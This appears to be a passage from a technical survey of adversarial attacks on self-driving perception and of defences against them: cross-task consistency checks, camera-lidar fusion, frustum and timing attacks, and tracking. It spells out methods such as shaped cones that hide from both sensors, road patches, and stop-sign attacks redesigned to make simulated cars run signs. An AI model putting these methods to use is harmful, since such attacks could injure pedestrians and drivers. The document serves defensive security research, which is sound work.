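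Klingner and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with full knowledge can't easily fool the detector. They suggest that the attacker's goals conflict, since a step that makes the edges match the current outputs may leave them not matching the next ones. But the agreement term may also have been too weak to matter, because its value is bounded, whereas the segmentation loss can keep growing as the attack succeeds. Raising the term's weight from 0.01 to 1 changed the detection rates by only a few points, as expected if the other terms were much larger. A stronger test would keep increasing the weight until either the alarms stopped or the attack no longer did any damage.

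The researchers also tested their detector against Orthogonal-PGD, an attack that had defeated most leading detectors for image classifiers. The detector caught 89% of these attacks on Cityscapes at strength 4, but only 62% on KITTI at strength 8.

All of these attacks targeted the whole scene. An attack that removes only the pedestrians would leave nearly all the edges in place, and a distant pedestrian's depth edges are faint even without an attack.

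### Comparing boxes with masks

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare lists of objects instead of edges. Their method, which they presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, uses an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object, and an instance segmentation network, which marks each object's pixels separately. Two detections match if their boxes overlap sufficiently (for example, with an intersection-over-union above 50%) and their labels are the same. With $n$ matches among $N_{\text{det}}$ detected and $N_{\text{seg}}$ segmented objects, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two matching rates, which simplifies to

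$$C = \frac{2n}{N_{\text{det}}+N_{\text{seg}}}$$

If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation network finds eight, and seven of them match, the score is 14/18, or 0.78. A score below a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

The experiments used 30 pairs of networks and 1,000 street images from the BDD100K dataset. Each 40-step attack had a bound of 16 and targeted one network at a time. Every pair gave an attacked image a higher suspicion score than a clean one in over 85% of random comparisons, and the best pairs did so in 99.9%.

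The best pairs shared the same type of backbone, which is surprising because attacks transfer easily between such networks. An attack on one detector cut the mean average precision (mAP, here out of 100) of a segmentation network with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two networks made different mistakes. For example, the detector reported far more false riders and motorcycles, so hardly any objects matched. Such a pair is good for detecting attacks but poor for correcting them by voting, since neither output is usable once the attack has succeeded.

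For an attacker who targets both networks, Chen and colleagues report results on one pair:

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation network | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, and aiming for agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Attacking both networks made their outputs more consistent than attacking one, and adding a term for agreement to the attack's loss made them more consistent still. When that term had a weight of 0.995 and the two task losses shared the remaining 0.005, the check rated an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence works against adaptive attacks, though they say the attack's loss could be improved. The attack still reduced both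 networks' performance to almost nothing, so the attacker could give up some damage in exchange for more agreement. The scores in the table also come from a pair with different backbones, not from one of the shared-backbone pairs that the paper recommends.

The score is also insensitive to small changes. Suppose both networks find the same ten objects, and an attack removes one pedestrian from the detector's list. The score falls from 1 to 18/19, or about 0.95, which is still above the clean average in the table. If the attack removes the pedestrian from both lists, the score stays at 1.

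### Overlapping patches and successive frames

A system can also check whether a segmentation network's outputs are consistent with each other. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) describes a test that picks several random pairs of overlapping patches from the image, segments each patch separately, and computes the mIoU between each pair's results in the region they share. The class a network assigns to a pixel depends partly on the surrounding pixels. On a clean image, the class usually stays the same when the surroundings change, but an attack computed for the full image may stop working when the network processes only part of it.

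Attackers can't know which patches the system will pick, but they can average the gradient over many random choices, as they can against other randomised defences. The attack then has to work in most patches, which may require a larger perturbation.

The system can also compare successive frames. At 50 km/h and 20 frames a second, a car moves 0.7 metres between frames, so a pedestrian should reappear in nearly the same place. A depth map helps predict where, because each pixel's expected movement depends on its distance and the car's motion. If a pedestrian vanishes from one frame to the next, the system can raise an alarm. This would work best against an attack that starts in the middle of a scene, or a sticker that takes effect only at certain angles. A universal pattern that hides the pedestrian from the beginning produces no sudden change, so comparing frames would not reveal it.

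### Does a second task make segmentation more robust?

Detecting an attack does not correct the network's outputs. The 2020 study by Klingner and colleagues instead aimed to make the network less vulnerable to attacks by training it on a second task. The network learned to segment Cityscapes images and simultaneously to estimate depth in KITTI videos. The depth training needs no labels, because the network can use its depth estimate to reconstruct one video frame from the next and learn from the error. The researchers discarded the depth decoder after training, so the finished network needs no more computation than one trained on segmentation alone.

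mIoU on clean Cityscapes images rose from 63.5% to 67.4%. Under the one-step attack at strength 4, the multi-task network kept 52% of its clean score, compared with 30% for the network trained only on segmentation. At strength 8 they kept 32% and 10%, or roughly 21.5% and 6% in absolute mIoU. The multi-task network also did better under an iterated attack. Neither network was trained on attacked images.

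There is a theoretical argument for such gains, by Mao and colleagues. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), restate it as follows. If an attacker targets $M$ equally weighted tasks at once, the average rise in the combined loss is approximately

$$K\sqrt{\frac{1+\frac{2}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i}\rho_{ij}}{M}}$$

where $K$ depends on the perturbation bound and the tasks, and $\rho_{ij}$ measures how similar the gradients of tasks $i$ and $j$ are. With unrelated gradients, $\rho_{ij}$ is zero and the rise is $K/\sqrt{M}$, so an attack on four tasks has half the effect of an attack on one. The tasks pull the pixels in different directions, and the pulls partly cancel. With identical gradients, the rise stays at $K$ and extra tasks bring nothing. The formula holds only for small perturbations. It also describes the combined loss, so it does not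 show that segmentation becomes harder to attack on its own.

Ghamizi and colleagues tested the idea on 935 networks, covering combinations of eleven tasks on the Taskonomy dataset. They confirmed the benefit when they limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation. When they limited the largest change to any pixel, as most attacks in this field do, extra tasks did not reliably help. They also found no reliable benefit for bounds above 4 or for larger encoders. With two larger ResNet encoders, 80% of the networks trained on several tasks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

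The measure is the increase in error under attack relative to the error on clean images. At a bound of 8, projected gradient descent raised the segmentation error by 82% for a network trained only on segmentation and by 86% for one that also estimated depth. This measure is slightly biased against a second task that improves clean accuracy, because the same error under attack then counts as a larger increase.

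Changing the weights of the tasks in training lowered the increase for segmentation with depth only under the weaker attack, where weights chosen for clean accuracy reduced it from 86% to 52%. Under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size, *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* reports increases of 92% with those weights, 91% with equal weights and 89% for segmentation alone. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the apparent gain under the weaker attack to gradient masking.

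Some combinations did help. Auto-PGD increased the error of a network that estimates surface direction by 19 times its clean error, and adding segmentation reduced that increase to 13 times. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters more than their number, and that adding a vulnerable task can weaken the whole network. A developer can compare combinations on a small encoder to save compute, since results on one correlated strongly (0.94) with those on a larger encoder.

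### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies of segmentation with depth used a ResNet-18 encoder and attacks at a strength of 8, but one found a large gain and the other a slight loss. Their training data may explain the difference. The 2020 network also saw about 29,000 images from a second dataset, while Taskonomy supplies labels for all the tasks on the same images. Klingner and colleagues attribute at least part of the benefit to the greater variety of images. Even when they blocked the depth task's gradients from reaching the encoder, clean accuracy did not fall back to that of the single-task network, because the extra images still affected how the encoder normalises its features.

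The attacks also differed, with the 2020 study using the one-step attack and a basic iterated one. That study also tuned the balance between the tasks, and in the later study the benefit of this kind of adjustment disappeared under Auto-PGD. The 2020 results don't rule out the same outcome for that network, and Halmosi and colleagues' tests make it likely, since the network was never trained on attacked images.

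The disagreement is mainly over the general advice. Klingner and colleagues recommend training on several tasks to make models more robust, but Ghamizi and colleagues show that this often fails. The narrower result, that unlabelled video improved a segmentation network on clean images and under weak attacks, is compatible with the later findings. Running Auto-PGD on the 2020 network and on a single-task network trained with the same extra images would settle most of the remaining disagreement.

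### Fooling every task through a shared encoder

Consistency checks rely on the difficulty of fooling several tasks at once. Ghamizi and colleagues' results show how much this difficulty depends on the attack. In the network that performed segmentation and depth estimation, an ordinary attack on depth alone increased the depth error by 5.7 times its clean value. The same attack on both tasks increased it by only 2.0 times, apparently because the segmentation loss dominated the gradient.

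They then designed an attack that reweights the tasks at every step, according to how quickly each one's loss is rising, to keep the attack balanced between them. This attack increased the depth error by 12.9 times and the segmentation error by 91%, damaging each task more than the ordinary attack did when it targeted that task alone. Much of the apparent difficulty of fooling both tasks had come from a poorly balanced attack.

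Fooling both tasks is still easier than fooling them consistently, and Ghamizi and colleagues did not measure agreement. A shared encoder, however, gives the attacker a way to get agreement almost for free. Suppose the attacker edits a street photograph $x$ to make a version $x'$ without the pedestrian, and writes $E$ for the encoder. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \big\|E(x+\delta) - E(x')\big\|_2^2$$

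If the features match closely, every decoder produces what it would have produced for the empty street. The depth map and the segmentation then agree, and so would the outputs of any additional tasks. The attacker does not need to know anything about the decoders. DVERGE uses the same kind of search during training. The attack would be harder against the network in the 2022 detector, because its decoders also use features from earlier layers of the encoder, which the attacker would have to match too. Klingner and colleagues did not try this kind of attack.

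Using a separate network for each task, as Chen and colleagues do, removes this shortcut. But it takes more computation, and the attacker can still include both networks in the loss.

The comparison with the image itself is harder for an attacker to satisfy. A pedestrian in a dark coat may differ from a pale wall behind them by 100 brightness levels, and a perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 8 levels can reduce that contrast by at most 16. The outline therefore stays in the image even when both outputs show an empty street. A detector could flag strong closed outlines in the image that match nothing in either output. It would also flag shadows, road markings and posters, and it might miss a pedestrian in grey against a grey road because the contrast is too low.

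## Checking one sensor against another

A pedestrian in grey clothes may hardly stand out from a grey road in a camera image, and every network or task that uses the image has the same difficulty. Lidar does not need this contrast, because it measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. Altering camera pixels also leaves the lidar data unchanged. Separate sensors therefore seem to offer the independence that several networks sharing one image lack.

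Checking one sensor against another protects a vehicle only if the attacker cannot reach all the sensors at once, the system uses the sensors that still work, and the system can tell which sensor is wrong when they disagree.

### How fusion combines the sensors

A camera records colour and fine detail but no distances. Lidar produces a three-dimensional cloud of points without colour. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it works better in fog and rain but locates objects less precisely. Sensor fusion combines such data. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 papers on attacks against vehicle perception, describes two main designs for it.

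Early fusion joins the data before any network has decided what is in the scene. The system projects the lidar points $P$ onto the camera image $I$ and puts the features of both side by side:

$$F = \big[\phi_{\text{img}}(I);\; \phi_{\text{pc}}(T P)\big]$$

Here $\phi_{\text{img}}$ and $\phi_{\text{pc}}$ extract the features, and $T$ converts lidar positions into the camera's coordinates. One network then detects objects from $F$. Many recent detectors join the features at a later layer, but they also produce a single list of objects.

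In late fusion, each sensor has its own network and its own list. A lidar box $b_L$ and a camera box $b_C$ count as the same object if they overlap enough in the image:

$$\text{IoU}\big(\text{Proj}(b_L),\, b_C\big) > \tau$$

Further rules determine how to handle an object that appears in only one list. Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two driving systems with public code, use this kind of late fusion.

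### One object that fools camera and lidar

A sticker changes what a camera records but not an object's shape, and a laser aimed at the lidar is not known to have much effect on camera networks. An attacker could use both, but would have to synchronise them. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that changing the shape of an object on the road is a simpler way to attack both sensors. A different shape reflects the laser pulses from different points and changes the shading in the camera image.

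They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the corner points of its surface. In substance, the attacker looks for a shape $S'$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\,c_{\text{cam}}(t(S')) + c_{\text{lidar}}(t(S'))\,\big]$$

where $c_{\text{cam}}$ and $c_{\text{lidar}}$ are the confidences with which the two networks detect the object, and $t$ shifts and turns it at random so that the attack works from different positions. No coordinate of a corner point may move by more than 2 centimetres.

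Lidar networks commonly divide space into cells and work with statistics of the points in each cell. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a tiny movement usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. To get a usable gradient, Cao and colleagues replaced this hard boundary with a smooth approximation. A search without gradients succeeded in only 9% of scenes, and random dents of similar size succeeded in 8%.

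The optimised cone succeeded in all 100 street scenes. Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining the two lists could have recovered the object. With a limit of half a centimetre, the cone still succeeded in 76% of scenes. A bench also succeeded every time, and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in succeeded in 91 to 97% of scenes, depending on the networks. Toy cars designed against one pair of networks also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time.

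In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone every time. There is less evidence from physical tests. A lidar on a real car detected a specially shaped 75-centimetre cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99, but that test had no camera. To test both sensors together, the researchers printed a small cone and placed it on a model road. Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions, all equivalent to about 3 metres from the car at full scale.

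Cao and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker and tested only late fusion with fixed rules. Yang (2025) reports in *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* that attacks on networks that fuse the data themselves almost always succeed when they perturb both camera and lidar data. The perturbations also transferred between networks of very different designs.

Adding radar makes the attack harder but not impossible. In an experiment described in *Malicious attacks against multi-sensor fusion in autonomous driving* (2024), two small objects kept a vehicle hidden from a real-world test vehicle that used lidar, camera and radar together. Systems that use only camera and radar are cheap and common, but Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues say in *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks* that the behaviour of such systems under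 attack is largely unexplored.

### Patches that defeat fusion through the camera alone

An attacker may not need to interfere with the lidar. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six detectors that fuse camera and lidar data inside the network, using only printed patterns that the camera could see. Attacking through the camera should have been harder than attacking through the lidar, because lidar is more useful for locating objects in three dimensions, and detectors that use lidar alone clearly outperform those that use cameras alone.

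They first mapped which parts of the image each detector was sensitive to. Let $x$ be the image, $l$ the unaltered lidar data, $p$ a pattern covering the whole image and $M$ a mask with values between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel. The search minimises

$$\big\|f\big(x\odot(1-M) + p\odot M,\; l\big)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\|M\|^2$$

where $f$ gives the confidence scores of the detected objects. The first term rewards making objects disappear, and the second penalises showing the pattern. The mask therefore stays open only where the pattern does most damage.

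Four of the detectors were sensitive mainly on the objects. The other two, both versions of BEVFusion, were sensitive everywhere, including on empty road. Cheng and colleagues then made and tested two patches, one to attach to a vehicle and one to lay on the road.

| Detector | Vehicle's score, no patch | Vehicle's score, patch on it | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
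| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion (Peking University) | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

The patch covered about a ninth of the vehicle's rear and brought every detector's average score below 0.3, the minimum the evaluation counted as a detection. Lidar gave slight protection, since the score fell by 79% on average for the detectors that combined lidar with cameras and by 90% for the detector that used only cameras.

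The road patch worked on only two detectors, but on those it affected the detection of all nearby objects. On the Peking University version of BEVFusion, it cut average precision for pedestrians from 0.990 to 0.242. A larger patch, 3 by 5 metres, lowered mean average precision by 59 to 71% at distances of 7 to 9 metres, but by less than 1% at 10 metres.

Cheng and colleagues also photographed three people at a crossing, with and without a printed patch on the road, and inserted the photographs into existing recordings that contained pedestrians in similar positions. In both cases, the detector received the original lidar data, which still showed people there. With the patch, the pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

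The likely reason is that the camera and lidar nearly always agree in ordinary training data, so training doesn't teach the network what to do when one of them is badly wrong. Disturbed camera features pass into the same layers as the intact lidar features, and nothing in the network checks what the lidar alone would have found.

These tests covered one stationary scene for the road patch and one target vehicle for the other, and assumed a white-box attacker. They did not include late fusion, in which a camera patch cannot affect the lidar's list of detected objects. Pajic (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, studied attackers who alter sensor data inside the vehicle with only partial information. Attacks on the camera alone had limited effect in systems with several sensors, while attacks on lidar were critical. The two studies don't conflict, because they assume attackers with very different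 knowledge. Together they suggest that a developer should measure how much a fused detector relies on each sensor, since the amount of redundancy in the hardware doesn't determine this.

### Which sensor is wrong?

Suppose the lidar shows a person-sized object 15 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road. Either a patch has hidden a real pedestrian from the camera, or someone has used a laser to create a false object in the lidar data. Braking is right in the first case but could be dangerous in the second if a lorry is close behind.

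When the lidar reports a pedestrian and the camera does not, known error rates can show which is more likely to be right in ordinary driving. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 1 frame in 100, and the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 100. The lidar almost never misses a pedestrian at this distance, and reports a false one in 1 of every 100,000 empty frames. The camera then misses a real pedestrian in about 1 frame in 10,000, and the lidar reports a false one in about 1 in 100,000, so the pedestrian is about ten times more likely to be real than false. But an attacker with a laser can make the false object appear in every frame, so the lidar's false-detection rate from ordinary driving no longer applies.

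With a fixed rule, the system doesn't need to estimate who is attacking. It accepts an object if at least $k$ of its $n$ sensors report it. An attacker must then fool $k$ sensors to create a false object, or $n-k+1$ to hide a real one, so that fewer than $k$ still report it. The two numbers add up to $n+1$.

| Rule | Sensors to fool to hide an object | Sensors to fool to create one |
|---|---|---|
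| Either of two | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two | 1 | 2 |
| Any of three | 3 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All of three | 1 | 3 |

With two sensors, any rule for combining their readings allows one kind of attack to succeed by fooling only one sensor. Resisting both kinds requires at least three sensors. In the example, a radar echo from 15 metres would confirm the pedestrian under the two-of-three rule, and the absence of an echo would count against the lidar reading.

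However, the third sensor's reading may be ambiguous. A radar with an angular resolution of 5 degrees can't distinguish side-by-side objects less than about 1.3 metres apart at a range of 15 metres, or 4.4 metres apart at 50 metres, so its echo might come from a metal post beside the pedestrian. A missing echo is also weak evidence that nobody is there, because people reflect radio waves much less strongly than cars do. If the radar reading is too uncertain to use, the system still has only two sensors that disagree.

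Experiments with colour and infrared cameras show a drawback of accepting an object from either of two sensors. Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026), in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, merge the outputs of two object detectors on drone images. If two boxes overlap by at least 50%, the system uses the infrared one, and otherwise it keeps both. The table gives results for images with random noise added. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects reported.

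| Input | Precision | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 60.19% | 59.83% | 20.34% |
| Infrared | 66.47% | 91.15% | 27.45% |
| Both | 51.78% | 93.27% | 28.38% |

With the colour camera added, the system found 2 percentage points more of the real objects than with infrared alone, but nearly half of its detections were now false. Most of the apparent benefit of fusion came from infrared being the better sensor in this test.

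*Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment from the same project that also includes clean images. Compared with the colour camera alone, fusion raised mAP from 39.87% to 53.31% on clean images and from 16.23% to 20.89% under noise. It did not make the system less sensitive to noise, since the fused system kept 39% of its clean score and the colour camera alone kept 41%.

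Random noise is also much weaker than an optimised attack. Pikoulis and colleagues tested a patch designed for both cameras, whose score during the search was

$$r = \min(r_{\text{infrared}},\, r_{\text{colour}})$$

where each term is the attack's success on one camera. The search can raise this score only by improving the patch where it works less well, so it can't settle for fooling one camera. The resulting patch suppressed detection in the colour, infrared and fused outputs, although infrared suffered somewhat less.

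### Training fusion to cope with a bad sensor

Since ordinary training rarely shows a network one good sensor and one bad one, a developer can create such examples. With camera image $x$, lidar data $l$ and true objects $y$, the training could minimise the worse of two losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(\max_{\delta\in\Delta_{\text{cam}}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta,\, l),\, y\big),\;\; \max_{\eta\in\Delta_{\text{lidar}}} L\big(f_\theta(x,\, l+\eta),\, y\big)\Big)\Big]$$

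In this form of adversarial training, the attacker may change the data from either sensor but not both. The set $\Delta_{\text{cam}}$ contains the permitted changes to the camera image, such as any pattern inside a patch, and $\Delta_{\text{lidar}}$ contains the permitted changes to the lidar data, such as a limited number of false points.

The network would learn to keep an object that only the lidar shows, which addresses the camera patches of Cheng and colleagues. But its training would also include false lidar objects, which it should learn to ignore. It can do both only if attacked data look different from genuine data. If a false lidar object is indistinguishable from a real pedestrian, training cannot resolve the conflict any better than a fixed rule. Such training also does not cover attacks that change both sensors.

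Cao and colleagues tried simpler defences against their shaped objects. Retraining a camera network on images containing the attacked bench reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 69%. They also tried adversarial training, using a two-step attack to save time, but their attack still succeeded in 95% of cases. They suggest that two steps are too few to find effective shapes during training.

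Of the defences that clean the data without retraining, smoothing worked best. It lowered the adversarial cone's success rate to 66% without reducing detection of normal cones. The attack did not take smoothing into account, and one that did would probably succeed more often. Cao and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can bypass all the cleaning methods they tested.

Researchers often recommend fusion without testing it. Khan and colleagues count 16 papers, out of the 48 they examined, that propose a defence using several sensors. They write that such proposals come without evidence that the fusion would withstand the attack in question. Only six of the 48 studies attack the fusion stage.

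### False objects that pass a cross-sensor check

The trade publication Inside Autonomous Vehicles explains that a consistency check between camera and lidar can detect false lidar points that are wildly out of place in the camera image. To pass this check, an attacker therefore needs false points that fit the image.

An attacker can add false lidar points that are consistent with a camera image because a single camera measures an object's direction but not its distance. The box around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid of space that widens with distance, called a frustum. Lidar points anywhere in the frustum project into the same part of the image. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the frustum attack, in which the attacker places false points in this space. The attack worked on six perception designs, some using lidar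 alone and others combining it with a camera. It also evaded three specialised defences against false lidar points, and the attacker doesn't need any knowledge of the perception networks.

The overlap rule for late fusion lets an attacker place a false car within a range of distances. Suppose a real car stands 30 metres away and the lidar reports a false car of the same size in the same direction at distance $d$. The false car's box in the image is $30/d$ times as wide and as high as the real car's. The overlap score is $(d/30)^2$ if the false car is nearer and $(30/d)^2$ if it is farther away. With a threshold of 0.5, the false car passes the check anywhere between about 21 and 42 metres. A stricter threshold narrows the range but also rejects more genuine matches, because the boxes from two networks never line up perfectly.

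Stereo cameras, set a known distance apart, can estimate depth and so also narrow the range. In ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Pajic recommends them as a more reliable check on lidar. He adds that no software has been validated well enough to decide whether the cameras and lidar agree, or what to do if they don't.

An attacker can also make both sensors detect the same nonexistent object, so that a check for disagreement misses the attack. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026), an infrared projection makes the camera network detect an object that isn't there, while false lidar points supply a matching shape in the same place. Khan and Hasan emulated these effects in recorded data rather than performing the attack with real projectors and lasers, which would have to stay aligned on a moving car.

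Pajic's 2023 study proposes monitoring disagreement between sensors over time. The system tracks objects separately in each sensor's data and compares the tracks instead of single detections. A false object has to move plausibly in both sensors' data for as long as the attack lasts. This is harder than passing a single check, but a false object that stands still on the road needs only a simple track.

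### Genuine data at the wrong time

Fusion also depends on the sensors recording the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker inside the vehicle's network who delays one sensor's data without changing their content. At ten lidar frames a second, a one-frame delay puts an oncoming car's lidar points nearly 3 metres from where they should be if both cars are travelling at 50 km/h. A one-frame lidar delay lowered mAP for cars by up to 88.5%. Object tracking depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay lowered tracking accuracy for cars by 73%.

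Checking each sensor's data separately would not reveal this attack, because every frame is genuine. Shahriar (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, presents a detector called AION that compares the two streams. It learns features that change smoothly over time and are similar for camera and lidar data from the same moment. It then uses dynamic time warping, a standard method for aligning two sequences. If $d(c_i, l_j)$ is the difference between camera frame $i$ and lidar frame $j$, the cost of the best alignment up to those frames is

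$$D(i,j) = d(c_i, l_j) + \min\big\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\big\}$$

When the streams are synchronised, the best alignment pairs camera frame 1 with lidar frame 1, 2 with 2, and so on. If the lidar is two frames late, camera frame 5 best matches lidar frame 7. AION computes an alarm score from such shifts.

On two driving datasets, AION scored an attacked sequence as more suspicious than a clean one in about 95% of random comparisons when the attack affected one sensor, and in about 92% for most attacks on both sensors. Attacks on both sensors are harder for any method of this kind to detect, because two streams with the same delay stay aligned with each other. Detecting a shared delay would require a separate trusted clock. Delays are also hard to detect when the vehicle is standing in an empty street, because consecutive frames look nearly the same, although a delay does little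 harm there.

### Multiplying two failure rates

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has argued for keeping the sensors separate. In its True Redundancy design, one subsystem perceives the road with only cameras and another with only lidar and radar, and each must be good enough to support driving by itself. The company says the two are independent enough for engineers to multiply their failure rates. If each dangerously misses something once in 10,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. The company could then test each subsystem for tens of thousands of hours instead of testing the whole system for hundreds of millions.

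Separation does solve the problem that Cheng and colleagues found, because a patch seen by the cameras cannot disturb the features of the other subsystem. The multiplication, though, is valid only if the failures are independent. If both subsystems have the same failure rate $p$ per hour and their failures have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

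If each sensor fails with probability $p = 0.0001$ and the correlation between their failures is only 0.01, both fail together about one time in a million, a hundred times more often than if the failures were independent. Heavy rain, a partly hidden child or an unusual vehicle could easily cause this much correlation, since each could make both sensors fail at once (a common-mode failure).

Testing the subsystems separately cannot reveal the correlation between their failures. To show with 95% confidence that they fail together less than once in 100 million hours, a company would need about 300 million hours of driving with both running and no joint failure. The argument was meant to avoid this testing, and Butler and Finelli described the same difficulty for software.

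The calculation also covers only missed objects, and applies to a car that reacts when either subsystem reports something. Under that rule, the rates of false reports add up instead of multiplying. If each subsystem falsely reported an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the car would react to a false report about once every 5,000 hours.

An attacker can deliberately make different sensors fail together. On the roads where Cao and colleagues placed their cone, separate camera and lidar networks failed together every time. Failure rates measured without an attacker therefore don't predict failure rates under attack. The experiment doesn't show that Mobileye's design would fail, because radar in the second subsystem might have detected the cone.

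### Data from other vehicles

Cars can also use radio to share what they perceive. An oncoming car may see a child whom a parked van hides from the first car, and a patch or shaped object designed to work from one direction may not work from another. But each message also gives an attacker a way to mislead the car that receives it. A digital signature can show which car sent a report and that nobody changed it on the way, but the report may still be false because the sender's cameras were fooled or its owner is lying. If cars vote on what is there, an attacker who controls several senders has several votes.

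Pikoulis and colleagues propose giving less weight to what a vehicle or drone perceives when its images appear altered. Their system computes a perceptual hash, a short code that summarises an image's content, and reduces the weight if many of the hash's digits differ from those of a reference. This could expose crude tampering, but perceptual hashes are designed to ignore small changes in brightness, which most attacks with a small perturbation bound use. The check would also miss a sticker on a road sign, because the camera's image of the sign has not been altered.

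## Using these defences in a safety-critical system

The defences described so far were tested on individual images and scored by robust accuracy, mIoU or the share of attacks caught. A vehicle acts on a stream of images, and the software between the camera and the brakes can cancel out a perception error or make it worse. A defence that improves benchmark scores therefore reduces accidents only if it also changes what the vehicle does.

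### From one attacked frame to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that records 20 frames a second, and an attack hides a pedestrian in one frame. The car's tracker, which links detections from frame to frame, fills the gap with a predicted position, so the planner still receives a pedestrian and the car still brakes. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of several trackers. Baidu Apollo's tracker starts a track after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. Another drops a track only after 40 misses, or two seconds at this frame rate.

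To cause a collision, the attacker has to keep the car from tracking the pedestrian until it is too late to stop. The car needs about 28 metres to stop when braking gently at 3.4 m/s². If the detector normally finds a pedestrian at 60 metres, the car captures about 45 frames before it reaches that point, and any four consecutive detections in those frames start a track.

If the attack succeeds or fails independently on each frame, a track forms about 80% of the time when the attack's success rate is 50%, but only 0.4% of the time when it is 90%. A defence that cuts the success rate from 90% to 50% would therefore save most of the pedestrians, while one that cuts it from 100% to 90% would save almost none. In real driving, successful frames tend to cluster together, so the difference would be smaller, but equal gains on a benchmark can still have very unequal effects on the road.

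### Stop signs that fool the detector but not the car

Wang and colleagues measured this difference with adversarial stop signs from earlier research. They printed the signs, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then used those rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. Averaged over five pairings of attack and detector, the detectors missed the sign about 45% of the time, yet the simulated car never ran it at 25 to 35 mph.

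The attacks mostly worked when the car was still too far from the sign for a missed detection to matter. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and one detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

The researchers then designed attacks for the whole vehicle. They optimised the pattern only for distances between the point where the detector first finds a sign and the point where it is too late to brake. They also matched how often a camera sees a sign at each size, whereas earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common. A sign's width in pixels, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$.

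| Detector | Speeds (mph) | Sign missed, earlier attack | Sign run, earlier attack | Sign missed, redesigned attack | Sign run, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 | 71% | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25, 30 | 53% | 0% | 70% | 40%, 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25, 30, 35 | 41% | 0% | 62% | 10%, 80%, 100% |

Raising the detector's error rate by about 20 percentage points changed the car from always stopping to usually not stopping. The earlier attacks' zero success rates also depended on the settings. With other tracking and braking parameters, the earlier attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the stop sign in 18% of trials on average, and a printed T-shirt from earlier research led the car to hit the pedestrian wearing it in 47%. The redesigned T-shirt raised that to 82%. Tracking had stopped attacks that weren't designed to get past it, as often happens in tests of other defences.

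An attack can also do harm by delaying the car's reaction. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues, 2025) found that altering a stop sign's texture delayed automatic braking in the CARLA simulator.

### Tests on commercial cars

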